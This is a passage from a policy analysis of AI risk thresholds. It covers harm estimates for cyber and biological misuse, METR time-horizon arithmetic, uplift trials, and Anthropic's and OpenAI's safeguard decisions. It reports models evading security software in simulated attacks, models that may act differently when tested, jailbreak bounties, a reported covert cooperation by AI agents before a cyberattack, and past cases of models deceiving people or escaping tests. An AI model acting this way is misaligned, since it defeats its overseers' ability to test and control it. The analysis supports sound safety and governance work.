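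The other inputs are not much better supported. Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for the ten pathways to add up to $500 billion. They also counted only the extra attempts and left out any improvement in attacks that criminals would have made anyway. In the invented example, this shortcut would give $20 million instead of $40 million. If existing attackers also had the higher success rates that the researchers assume for phishing, fraud, ransomware and similar crimes, the total would rise by roughly $96 billion.

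On the other hand, the calculation leaves out AI's help to defenders, which would lower the total. If defensive AI cancelled all the added harm from the least sophisticated attacks, about $18 billion in added harm would remain. The conclusion that public access adds more than $1 billion a year is therefore fairly robust. Using the central figures, the inputs would have to be too high by a combined factor of 68 to reverse it.

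But the calculation can't show where to set the capability threshold. Its main measure of ability is a simulated attack on a corporate network, in which an AI model must complete 32 steps without help. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in six of ten attempts. The estimated added harm falls only to $55.9 billion for a model that finished it in two of ten attempts, and to $49.9 billion for a model that never finished it. Most of the harm comes from phishing and other simple crimes, and the researchers use the same estimates for those crimes whatever the model's score. By these estimates, a model would exceed a $1 billion limit long before it could break into a network by itself.

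Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold at which stricter safeguards would apply once a model completes the simulated attack from start to finish, using no more than 100 million tokens. They chose this point because no model had managed it before 2026, and because the difference between never succeeding and sometimes succeeding is harder to dispute than a cut-off such as 5%.

The proposal's formal rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. This is meant to guard against a single lucky run, but with the type of interval the proposal specifies, one success is always enough. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time therefore has a 40% chance of crossing the line in ten attempts and a 99% chance in a hundred, so testers must fix the number of attempts in advance, as the proposal requires.

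The method was meant to set a threshold in advance, but the proposal appeared in July 2026, three months after the first two models had crossed the threshold it proposes.

### Biological weapons

In biology, the same method produces no numerical estimate. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages: choosing and planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, formulating it as a weapon, delivering it, and evading detection. The attack's probability of success is the product of the probabilities of succeeding at each stage, given success at the earlier ones.

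Because the chances of success at each stage are multiplied together, help with the hardest stages can raise the overall chance the most. Suppose that a novice has a 50% chance of producing a workable plan, and then a 0.1% chance of completing all the later stages. An AI model that made a workable plan certain would only double the overall chance, from 0.05% to 0.1%. A model that didn't improve the plan but made success in the later stages ten times more likely would raise it to 0.5%. Current tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, and none measures delivery.

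This is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. An attacker who fails by one route may try another, and if two independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, there is a 19% chance that at least one will work. Automated laboratories and specialised biological design tools may also make the practical stages easier.

The greater difficulty is the lack of data on past attacks. Insurers, police and security firms have decades of records on cybercrime, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success are all hypothetical. Experts can estimate each of these, and surveying more experts may narrow the disagreement, but nobody can check the estimates against actual events.

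Anterola and colleagues can therefore only describe a possible threshold, which might apply when experts' estimates imply that a model doubles the chance of a successful attack, with the gains concentrated in acquisition, formulation and delivery. Nobody has yet collected those estimates in a form that the companies could share. Participants in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI gold standard risk tiers convening* (2025) recommended structured qualitative analysis where quantitative estimates don't work, and biology is a clear example. A government that waits for well-tested estimates of this risk before acting would in effect be waiting for attacks.

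### Automated AI research

For automated research, Anterola and colleagues set the threshold at AI progress of five times the earlier trend for at least three months. They use the rate of progress because automated research is not an attack, so there are no attempts or successes to multiply.

They derived this from the company policies. Over a year, Anthropic's doubled pace would bring one extra year of progress. If OpenAI's "several months" means three, its fivefold pace would bring fifteen months of progress in three, which is also one extra year. The researchers chose the fivefold version because reaching it takes a more advanced model, so every company should be able to accept it as a minimum.

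They measure progress with an index, developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, that combines many benchmarks into one score. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 161. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 in November 2025, 134 days earlier. Progress was therefore 43.6 points a year, 2.66 times the trend of 16.4 points a year for Anthropic's models between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To cross the line, Mythos Preview would have had to gain 30 points instead of 16.

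This is the easiest of the three proposals to apply, and outsiders can check the calculations. But the pace is the gain in score divided by the time between releases, so a developer could stay below the threshold by holding back a finished model. A faster pace might also come from buying more chips, although Anterola and colleagues argue that rapid progress deserves extra precautions whatever its cause. The index also measures only past progress. The jump to Mythos Preview happened before that model could help with research, so by the time the index shows a break, a more capable research assistant is already in use.

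### Disagreement among risk modellers

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to improve such calculations. The field has no agreed structure for a risk model, so teams that model the same danger differently may struggle to compare results. Most current risk models also treat their inputs as independent, although an AI model that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others. A risk model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be related.

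*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) instead proposes a Bayesian network, in which the probability of each event depends on the events that influence it. Such a network can include defences directly, but the number of probabilities that experts must supply can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

Every estimate of the harm AI adds depends on a baseline of how much harm would occur without it. That baseline will become harder to estimate as criminals and companies adopt AI in their ordinary work, because fewer attacks will happen without AI. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may eventually have to run experiments with recruited participants to establish it.

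### What experts prefer

No risk model can determine how much harm is acceptable or who should decide. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts the second question, and many others about thresholds, in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. GovAI, the OECD and Oxford researchers collaborated on the project. They invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and could skip any of them. Forty-five people took part in a separate public consultation.

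Participants agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), and almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They firmly rejected thresholds set by AI companies alone (−1.43) and mildly rejected those set by governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). The American state laws have since left companies to set the thresholds.

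Participants supported capability thresholds (1.13) and risk thresholds (1.07), but were lukewarm about compute thresholds (0.28). They gave only moderate support to the method that Koessler and colleagues recommend, using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds (0.56), probably because they also agreed that reliable ways of estimating AI risk don't exist (1.23). The average response was exactly zero on whether a model that exceeds a risk threshold should automatically stay unreleased.

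Participants from the private sector were less supportive of several of these ideas. They averaged −0.08 on basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, compared with 0.70 for everyone else. On notifying an independent public body when a model passes a capability threshold, they averaged 0.5, compared with 1.33 for everyone else. At most about 25 participants said they worked in the private sector, so these gaps only roughly indicate what industry thinks.

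The survey records the views of mostly policy-minded experts in late 2024, before developers began releasing models with extra safeguards against weapons advice. About 60% of those who gave a location lived in the United States, Britain or France. The questions largely took thresholds for granted, which Schuett and colleagues acknowledge may have made thresholds seem desirable. Jonas Schuett also co-wrote the paper on risk thresholds whose recommendations the survey tested. Participants gave similar support to three ways of justifying an acceptable level of risk: expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). These methods could lead to very different thresholds, since British and Swiss regulators' limits differ 100,000-fold for the same number of deaths.

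## Testing models against thresholds, and what developers did with the results

Developers test models on easier, safer tasks because fully testing a dangerous ability would often require a real attack. These tests can also give early warning, since a model should manage the easier tasks before it gains the dangerous ability. The interval between the two is the time available to prepare safeguards.

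In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), describes the usual reasoning as an inability argument. A developer gives its model harder and harder tasks until it starts to fail, and concludes that the model's ability ends there. The argument only works if a dangerous model would almost certainly have passed. Failing a test is good evidence of safety if 95% of the models that could guide a weapon-maker would pass it, but weak evidence if only half would. Painter worries that company reports too easily describe what a model did on a range of tests without arguing that the tests put an upper limit on its ability. His example is OpenAI's biology tests, which his colleague Luca Righetti had examined.

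Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, set a numerical safety margin for its tests. The company would test a model each time its effective computation, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, had grown fourfold. It aimed to design the tests so that a model would reach the alarm level with about a sixth of the effective computation it would need to become dangerous. If a model reached that level just after one test, the next test would still catch it in time, because fourfold growth would leave it short of the dangerous level.

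Few tests are still hard enough to give this assurance. METR built a set of AI research tasks meant to take a researcher eight hours, and Painter reported that models already did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours. Harder tasks also cost more, because testers have to pay skilled people to attempt them for comparison. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people try each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million.

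### Question sets

Question sets are the cheapest kind of test to run. A model answers written questions, such as why a laboratory procedure failed, and testers mark the answers. Leading models already outperform experts on several biology question sets.

Testers can also give the questions to people to measure how much a model helps them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of problems relevant to biological weapons. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those with a model were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

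The models alone often did better than the novices who used them. People who knew how to question the models would probably have got more out of them, so even a fourfold improvement may understate how much the models could help.

### Simulated networks

Cyber tests can come closer to a real attack, since hacking is done on computers. Testers build a private network, give the model ordinary hacking tools, and let it try to break in.

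Anterola and colleagues used a network called The Last Ones for their proposed cyber threshold. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model has to explore the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords or other credentials, and move from machine to machine to steal data from a protected internal database. The testers group the 32 steps into nine milestones and award partial credit, so they can see a model getting closer before it ever finishes. In that study, each model had five separate attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

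A few attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%. The test also gives every model the same initial access to the network, so it doesn't measure how well a model can gain access on its own.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested models in several simulated networks and also examined defences. Leading models exploited real flaws in websites, moved through company-like networks, and altered their attack code to get past security software. But they missed possible ways in, struggled with long sequences of steps after a break-in, and did much better on some runs than on others. They also set off warnings that a defender could have acted on, so a model that can complete an attack in an unguarded network may fail in a monitored one.

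### Trials with people

The closest substitute for a weapons test is a laboratory trial that compares people with and without access to an AI model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public one, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet but no AI models.

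Over eight weeks, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The main tasks were to grow cells, clone DNA and produce a virus of a type used in gene therapy. Together, these tasks resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received no protocol or list of materials to use, and the inventory included irrelevant materials.

Four people with models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). Of those with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for cloning. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

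This is less reassuring than it may seem, because the trial had only nine successes in total, too few to detect a moderate effect. The confidence interval runs from a 76% reduction in the chance of success to a 2.6-fold increase, so it includes the doubling that Anterola and colleagues suggested as a possible threshold for biology. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

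Zhang's study found that models made novices four times as accurate, while Hong's, published the same month, found no significant increase in novices' success. Anthropic's lower threshold for weapons depends on whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, and a company could have cited either study when judging whether its model met that threshold.

### Why a test can understate or overstate the danger

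Weak prompting, poor tools, too little computation or inexperienced users can make a test understate a model's ability. Participants in Hong's trial had four hours of training in using the models, while a determined attacker might practise for months.

A model's abilities can also grow after the test. Developers and users improve the software around it, and a better way of breaking a task into steps may let the same model finish work it failed at before. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings should expire when their assumptions stop holding. Anthropic tried to allow for such improvements in its 2023 policy, which counted a model as dangerous if further training costing less than 1% of the original training would make it so. A model may also recognise that it is being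 tested and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use.

Tests that overstate a model's abilities often do so because their tasks are tidier than real work. Test designers prefer tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared such tests with records of the tasks that researchers at Google and OpenAI gave to their AI agents. At Google, agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes. At OpenAI the figure was about 16 minutes, after Naam raised it to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of this gap arises because METR times people with general skills on its tasks rather than specialists, who might be up to ten times as fast.

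A few unusual tasks can also distort a score. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours half the time. That estimate fell to about 7 hours when the analysis left out publicly available tasks. A model may have seen the answers to public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR thought it more likely that the model was especially good at a handful of optimisation problems.

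Hong and colleagues used models without the usual safety filters, which is right for measuring ability, but a member of the public using models with those filters on might have got less help.

### How much warning a test gives

METR's main measure of progress is a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. METR defines length by how long the task takes a skilled person. It estimates each model's horizon by fitting a curve to the results on a large set of tasks, of which there were about 230 in early 2026. The model's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

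P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *h* is the time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 12 hours and an illustrative β of 0.6, a model would succeed half the time on 12-hour tasks, but 80% of the time only on tasks of about 1.2 hours. The lower success rate may be enough for a hacker who can try again cheaply.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimated that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling every 3.6 months. If a response takes L months and the horizon doubles every D months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) during the response, so the alarm must sound when the horizon is 1/2^(L/D) of the dangerous level.

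The table applies this to responses of different lengths. The last column uses a slower doubling time of 130.8 days (about 4.3 months), which METR's earlier *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated for the period since 2023.

| Time the response takes | Growth in that time | Alarm level, as a share of the dangerous level | Alarm level at the slower pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day review | 1.2 times | 83% | 85% |
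| Six months to build safeguards | 3.2 times | 31% | 38% |
| One year | 10 times | 10% | 14% |
| Two-year legislative process | 100 times | 1% | 2% |

Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can carry out attacks that would take a skilled person 100 hours. If safeguards take six months to build, work on them would have to start when models reach 31 hours. If a law takes two years to pass, work on it would have to start at one hour, which the best models reached in about March 2025. By November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. At the same pace they would reach 100 hours in about seven months, which is just enough time to build the safeguards but far too little to pass the law.

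The calculation assumes that growth continues at the same pace. Over METR's whole record, the doubling time was 196.5 days, which would mean 13-fold growth during a two-year process instead of 100-fold. But AI may be speeding up its own development. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they concluded the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

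It also assumes that the dangerous ability improves in step with software skills, which is reasonable for cyberattacks but much less so for laboratory biology. Even within software, performance on everyday work may improve at a different pace from test scores. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed 35% of research tasks lasting four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. The October figure is higher than the 23% they managed in March on tasks half as long, so the task length they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. METR's pace would imply almost a fourfold increase.

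Measurement error can also shorten the lead time. METR's estimates of a model's horizon are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, which at this pace equals 3.6 months of progress. A model that tests place at 31% of the dangerous level might really be at 63%, which would leave 2.4 months instead of six. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was even less certain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval from 5 to 66 hours, a range that would take more than 13 months to cross.

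Setting an alarm requires knowing both the time horizons and how fast they are growing, and the growth rate is the more certain of the two. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

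Capability also rises in steps, with each new model. At METR's pace, the horizon would grow 2.3-fold in the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. If one model were at 25% of the dangerous level, too low to trigger the alarm, the next might be at 58%, less than three months from the dangerous level. A government that tests only released models has even less time, because developers use stronger ones internally first.

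The most realistic tests are also the slowest. Nearly eight months passed between the start of Hong's laboratory trial and the publication of its results. METR's two most recent estimates imply that the horizon would have grown by a factor of 3.5 to 4.5 in that time. The trial could measure how much mid-2025 models helped novices, but people were using different models by the time the results came out.

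### Anthropic's stricter standard

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a standard with stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. It had not found that the model could help people make weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's policy required the stricter standard if a model reached the threshold, or if the company could not yet show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold, and the policy allowed it to apply ASL-3 as a precaution. It released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the older standard at the same time.

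The new safeguards were aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Separate AI classifiers monitored requests and answers and blocked a narrow range of dangerous ones. Anthropic paid outsiders to find universal jailbreaks, which are methods that reliably get past the safeguards. It also introduced more than 100 security controls to stop criminals or terrorists from stealing the model's weights. One of them limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. If the weights took up one terabyte and a thief could send out only ten gigabytes a day unnoticed, stealing them would take 100 days.

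Anthropic started work on the safeguards before it needed them. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them, but Anthropic expected that models in the near future might. Switching the safeguards on early let staff find problems while the danger was still uncertain, and Anthropic said it might remove them if further tests showed that the new model was below the threshold.

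This is the clearest case of an if-then commitment working as Karnofsky intended. The company had decided in advance what it would do, so when it was uncertain about the danger, it added protections instead of prolonging the debate. Painter had seen a similar effect inside companies. Once managers understood that missing safeguards could delay a future model, they hired more people to work on safety and security.

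Critics questioned the commitment's value. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post from the time of the launch, accused the company of retreating from earlier promises and noted that the United States had no binding rules to hold it to them. Anthropic acknowledged that the new standard wasn't meant to stop the most capable states from stealing the model, or to block every jailbreak. Anthropic also decided for itself whether the safeguards were good enough, a practice that Brundage and colleagues compare to companies "checking their own homework".

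### OpenAI's first High classifications

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the system as its first model with High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI wrote in its safety report that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was applying the safeguards as a precaution.

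OpenAI's first High classification for cyberattack came in February 2026, for a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The company again described the decision as precautionary, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, responded that OpenAI had not followed its own framework, which called for safeguards against the model itself misbehaving as well as against misuse by hackers. The group alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards against misbehavior and had therefore broken California's new law, SB 53. OpenAI agreed that it was treating the model as High but denied the allegation. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also act independently over long periods.

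OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the Critical threshold only about seven months after first giving a High classification for cyberattack. That is little more than the six months the calculation above allows for building safeguards.

### Anthropic's policy of February 2026

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the cyberattack category, for which the company had never settled on a threshold. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic continued to test its models for hacking ability, but that the policy no longer committed it to act on the results. About two months later, the company announced Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking.

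Anthropic's stated reasons for version 3.0 concerned the policy as a whole. Its biology tests had stopped producing clear results, and governments had not responded to the thresholds as it had hoped. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, also told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. A company that paused by itself might let a less careful rival take the lead.

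Painter gave *TIME* a mixed response. He saw the change as further evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He also worried that without clear thresholds, danger might rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic dropped the category to make way for Mythos, though it looks bad. The old policy had no cyber threshold for the model to cross, and Anthropic restricted the model anyway. But the company made that choice after learning what the model could do. A rule written in advance is supposed to provide protection in case a company with different managers, or under more commercial pressure, would choose differently.

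### Whether thresholds move as models approach them

To get around this problem, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that developers adopt the safeguards they would have promised if they had written their commitments several years ago. Someone writing in 2020 might have called for a pause if an AI system deceived people or pretended to share its developers' aims, broke out of a test environment, or showed some ability to act independently. AI models have since done all of these things, or come close. The post concludes that companies should stop development until safety researchers agree on the necessary safeguards and the companies have put them in place.

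The argument is based on a real weakness in voluntary thresholds. People get used to each new ability, so one that would have alarmed them five years earlier seems normal. A company can then move the threshold a little each time without making a decision that looks reckless.

But the conditions for 2020 were written with hindsight, which makes it easy to pick abilities that models now have. Nobody knows which abilities a careful author would have chosen then, and a real list might have included harmless ones, such as writing a convincing essay or passing a medical exam. The post replies that developers should pause when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for certainty. That supports caution, but it doesn't explain why guesses from 2020 should count for more than evidence from 2026.

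Some revisions do reflect what people have learned. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated a 50% success rate on a set of tasks as an early sign that a model could copy itself and survive without human help. Painter said he had come to worry more about automated AI research, because once AI can improve itself, it becomes hard to rule out any other dangerous ability. Replacing the self-copying threshold with one for automated research could therefore make a policy stricter. Removing the cyberattack threshold shortly before a breakthrough in that ability is harder to justify as a response to what people had learned.

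A developer could make such changes easier to judge by announcing them before it tests its next model and by reporting for a while how new models score under both the old and new wording. Even then, outsiders may not be able to tell whether a model has crossed the line. Infobae reports that METR, using Anthropic's own index, measured the company's progress at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling, falls within that range, so the true pace could be on either side of it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Readers could not check the reasoning because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration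 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company's explanation was that the information could help other developers move faster.

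## Theories of why governments wait

A government may wait for a dangerous capability to appear before regulating AI because it is sensible to wait for evidence, or because pressure from voters, lobbyists or foreign rivals discourages it from acting early. The law comes late either way, but the reason affects whether thresholds would help. A test that detects the capability should prompt a government to act if it was waiting for evidence, but may change very little if acting early would lose it an election or let a rival get ahead.

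### When waiting is cheaper

Suppose a government can pass a rule now, at a cost of 10, to prevent a harm that would cost 1,000. There is only a one in ten chance that the danger is real. If the government waits, it may get a warning in time to pass the same rule later at the same cost. If the warning comes too late, the country suffers the full harm.

Acting now costs 10 whatever happens. If *q* is the chance that the warning for a real danger comes in time, the expected cost of waiting is

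0.1 × [10q + 1,000(1 − q)] = 100 − 99q

Waiting costs less on average than acting now, which costs 10, only if *q*, the chance that the warning comes in time, is above 90/99, or about 91%. With a perfect warning, waiting would cost 1 on average, because nine times out of ten the government would never need the rule. The 9 it saves is the value of the information it gains by waiting. If the warning came in time only 80% of the time, waiting would cost 20.8 on average, more than twice as much as acting now.

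The result depends heavily on how likely the danger is. If the chance were 1% instead of 10%, the expected losses from waiting would be no greater than those from acting, even if no warning ever came. Two people can therefore do the same arithmetic and disagree about whether to wait because one thinks the danger is more likely.

The size of the harm matters too. If it were 100,000 instead of 1,000, the warning would have to come early enough in more than 99.9% of cases. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) extends this argument to ruin, a loss from which nobody can recover. It argues that waiting for conclusive evidence cannot work in this case, because the evidence arrives only with the ruin itself. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, accept the logic but doubt that it settles the question for AI, because advanced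 AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and because research would continue in authoritarian states if democracies restricted it.

The example also assumes that the early rule works, but legislators who don't yet understand a technology may regulate the wrong thing. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 US home-taping law, which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. They also cite SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model.

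If the early rule had only a 50% chance of working, and the government could still act later if it failed, the break-even point would fall from 91% to 81%. It would fall further if the first rule made a better one harder to adopt, which Winter and Bullock fear could happen because regulations are hard to change.

Economists make a similar case for delay in business. A company facing an uncertain investment that it can't reverse often does better to wait and learn more. With AI, though, waiting may lead to harm that nobody can undo, such as a pandemic, whereas legislators can repeal a mistaken law, although with difficulty.

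An unprepared government would struggle to get a 91% chance of a timely warning. If AI progresses at the pace METR recently estimated, a two-year legislative process would have to start when models were at 1% of the dangerous level in order to finish before they reached it.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that while a technology is new, a society can easily change how it develops but can't foresee which changes it will need. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. As an example of how hard it is to foresee harm, he cited an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

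In the invented example, acting late costs no more than acting early, but Collingridge would expect it to cost more. If acting late cost 50, the warning would have to come in time in about 95% of cases. Collingridge had little faith in forecasts, so he recommended making decisions that people could easily correct as they learned more.

In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma, in which governments must either act on thin evidence or wait and risk being unprepared. They say the dilemma arises because AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. They trace it to gaps in science, private information, market failures and slow institutions.

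Waiting alone would mostly help fill gaps in the science. It wouldn't tell a government what developers know about their own models, such as what data they used, which safety problems came up and how unreleased models perform. Outsiders can rarely repeat the developers' work, since the cost of training leading models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Companies also have weak incentives to look for harms that would fall on other people, especially if extra testing would let a competitor release first.

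Governments could instead put the burden of proof on developers. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* mentions risk management schemes that require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. Under such a rule, a lack of evidence delays the release rather than the safeguard. This protects against a sudden leap in capability, but it could also keep harmless models off the market, because it is hard to prove that a model can't do something.

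Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes sorting risks by how soon they could arise. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do all the cognitive work people can.) The company thinks waiting for conclusive evidence is not viable when foreseeable improvements could make severe harms possible. It would leave other risks until later if they depend on capabilities that aren't yet foreseeable, since safeguards are easier to design once people know how a capability will arise. This is sensible if the company can see far enough ahead, but Karnofsky's 2024 judgement about weapons advice was soon out of date.

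### Policy windows

Governments don't always act on good evidence. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why they take up some problems and ignore others. For the book, he interviewed people working on health and transport policy in Washington.

Kingdon described three streams that run largely independently. The problem stream contains conditions that officials have come to see as needing action, often after a crisis or a change in a statistic. The policy stream contains proposals that specialists have worked out, sometimes years before anyone wants them. The political stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. Major change becomes likely when the streams meet and someone attaches a ready proposal to a pressing problem, but this policy window usually closes quickly.

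If a criminal used an AI model to shut down a hospital, for example, the attack might put AI on the agenda, but Congress would still need a workable bill and a majority willing to pass it. Kingdon's theory gives supporters of thresholds a reason to write them early, even if no legislature is interested yet. Its weakness is that it fits both successes and failures too easily in hindsight. An analyst can almost always find a problem, a proposal and favourable politics after a law passes, and can name whichever was missing after a bill fails.

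In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht doubts that AI disasters will open useful policy windows. A supplier who grows suspicious and refuses an AI agent's order for a pathogen may prevent an attack, but few people will hear about it. If AI makes major disasters more likely without first causing smaller ones, governments may see only near-misses until something terrible happens.

Safeguards could make this pattern worse. They stop casual criminals, whose attacks would have been small but visible, but not determined groups that can get around them. If a company's filters stop a hundred amateurs and miss one well-funded group, the first AI-assisted attack the public sees may be very large. Successful prevention also removes the evidence that it was needed, so politicians may conclude that the danger was exaggerated.

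Even a real disaster may lead to the wrong response. Investigators might take months to discover that hackers used AI in an attack, and by then the government might have tightened network security and turned to other issues. The first AI scandal to attract wide attention could also involve a different use of AI, such as a deepfake that moves the stock market. Leicht thinks the first such event will matter most, because politicians will have taken positions by the time of the second.

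Leicht offers these as possibilities, without data on how often they happen, and a recent case fits only some of them. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action within weeks. This was a real attack, so it doesn't show that near-misses get attention, but it did far less damage than a catastrophe, and people soon learned that AI was responsible. Members of Congress can also demand action much more easily than they can pass a law.

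### Voters who distrust prevention

Politicians may also wait because prevention is bad for their careers. In the simplest version of this explanation, voters are short-sighted. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) shows that prevention can hurt politicians' careers even when voters are fully rational. In the paper's model, voters don't know politicians' motives. They are certain that incumbents spend too little on preventing disasters, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish any who spent more.

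A simplified example with invented numbers shows how hidden motives can produce this result. Suppose one politician in five secretly works for contractors who profit from flood defences. These politicians spend heavily on defences 90% of the time, and honest ones do so 30% of the time. When voters see heavy spending, the chance that the incumbent is dishonest rises from 20% to 43%:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.43

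An unknown challenger has only a 20% chance of being dishonest, so voters do better to replace an incumbent who spends heavily on defences, even if the defences were worth building. An incumbent who spends little has only about a 3% chance of being dishonest, and wins re-election.

Honest politicians who want to keep their jobs then cut their spending on prevention. This makes heavy spending look even more suspicious, so dishonest politicians who want to stay in office have a reason to cut theirs too. Nearly all incumbents end up underspending, and nearly all are re-elected. Voters would be better off if they could promise to reward prevention, but by election day the incumbent has already spent the money or not, so they just choose the more trustworthy candidate for the next term.

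The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a safety rule for developers costs the government little. But politicians who support such rules can attract the same suspicion. A senator who wants strict licensing because of the danger looks much like one who wants it to help a large developer keep out competitors. A law like California's, which puts its heavier duties only on the largest companies, should reduce this suspicion.

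Some evidence also counts against the model's central prediction. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, a survey study, finds strong public support for prevention and for candidates who pursue it.

### A race in which disaster changes nothing

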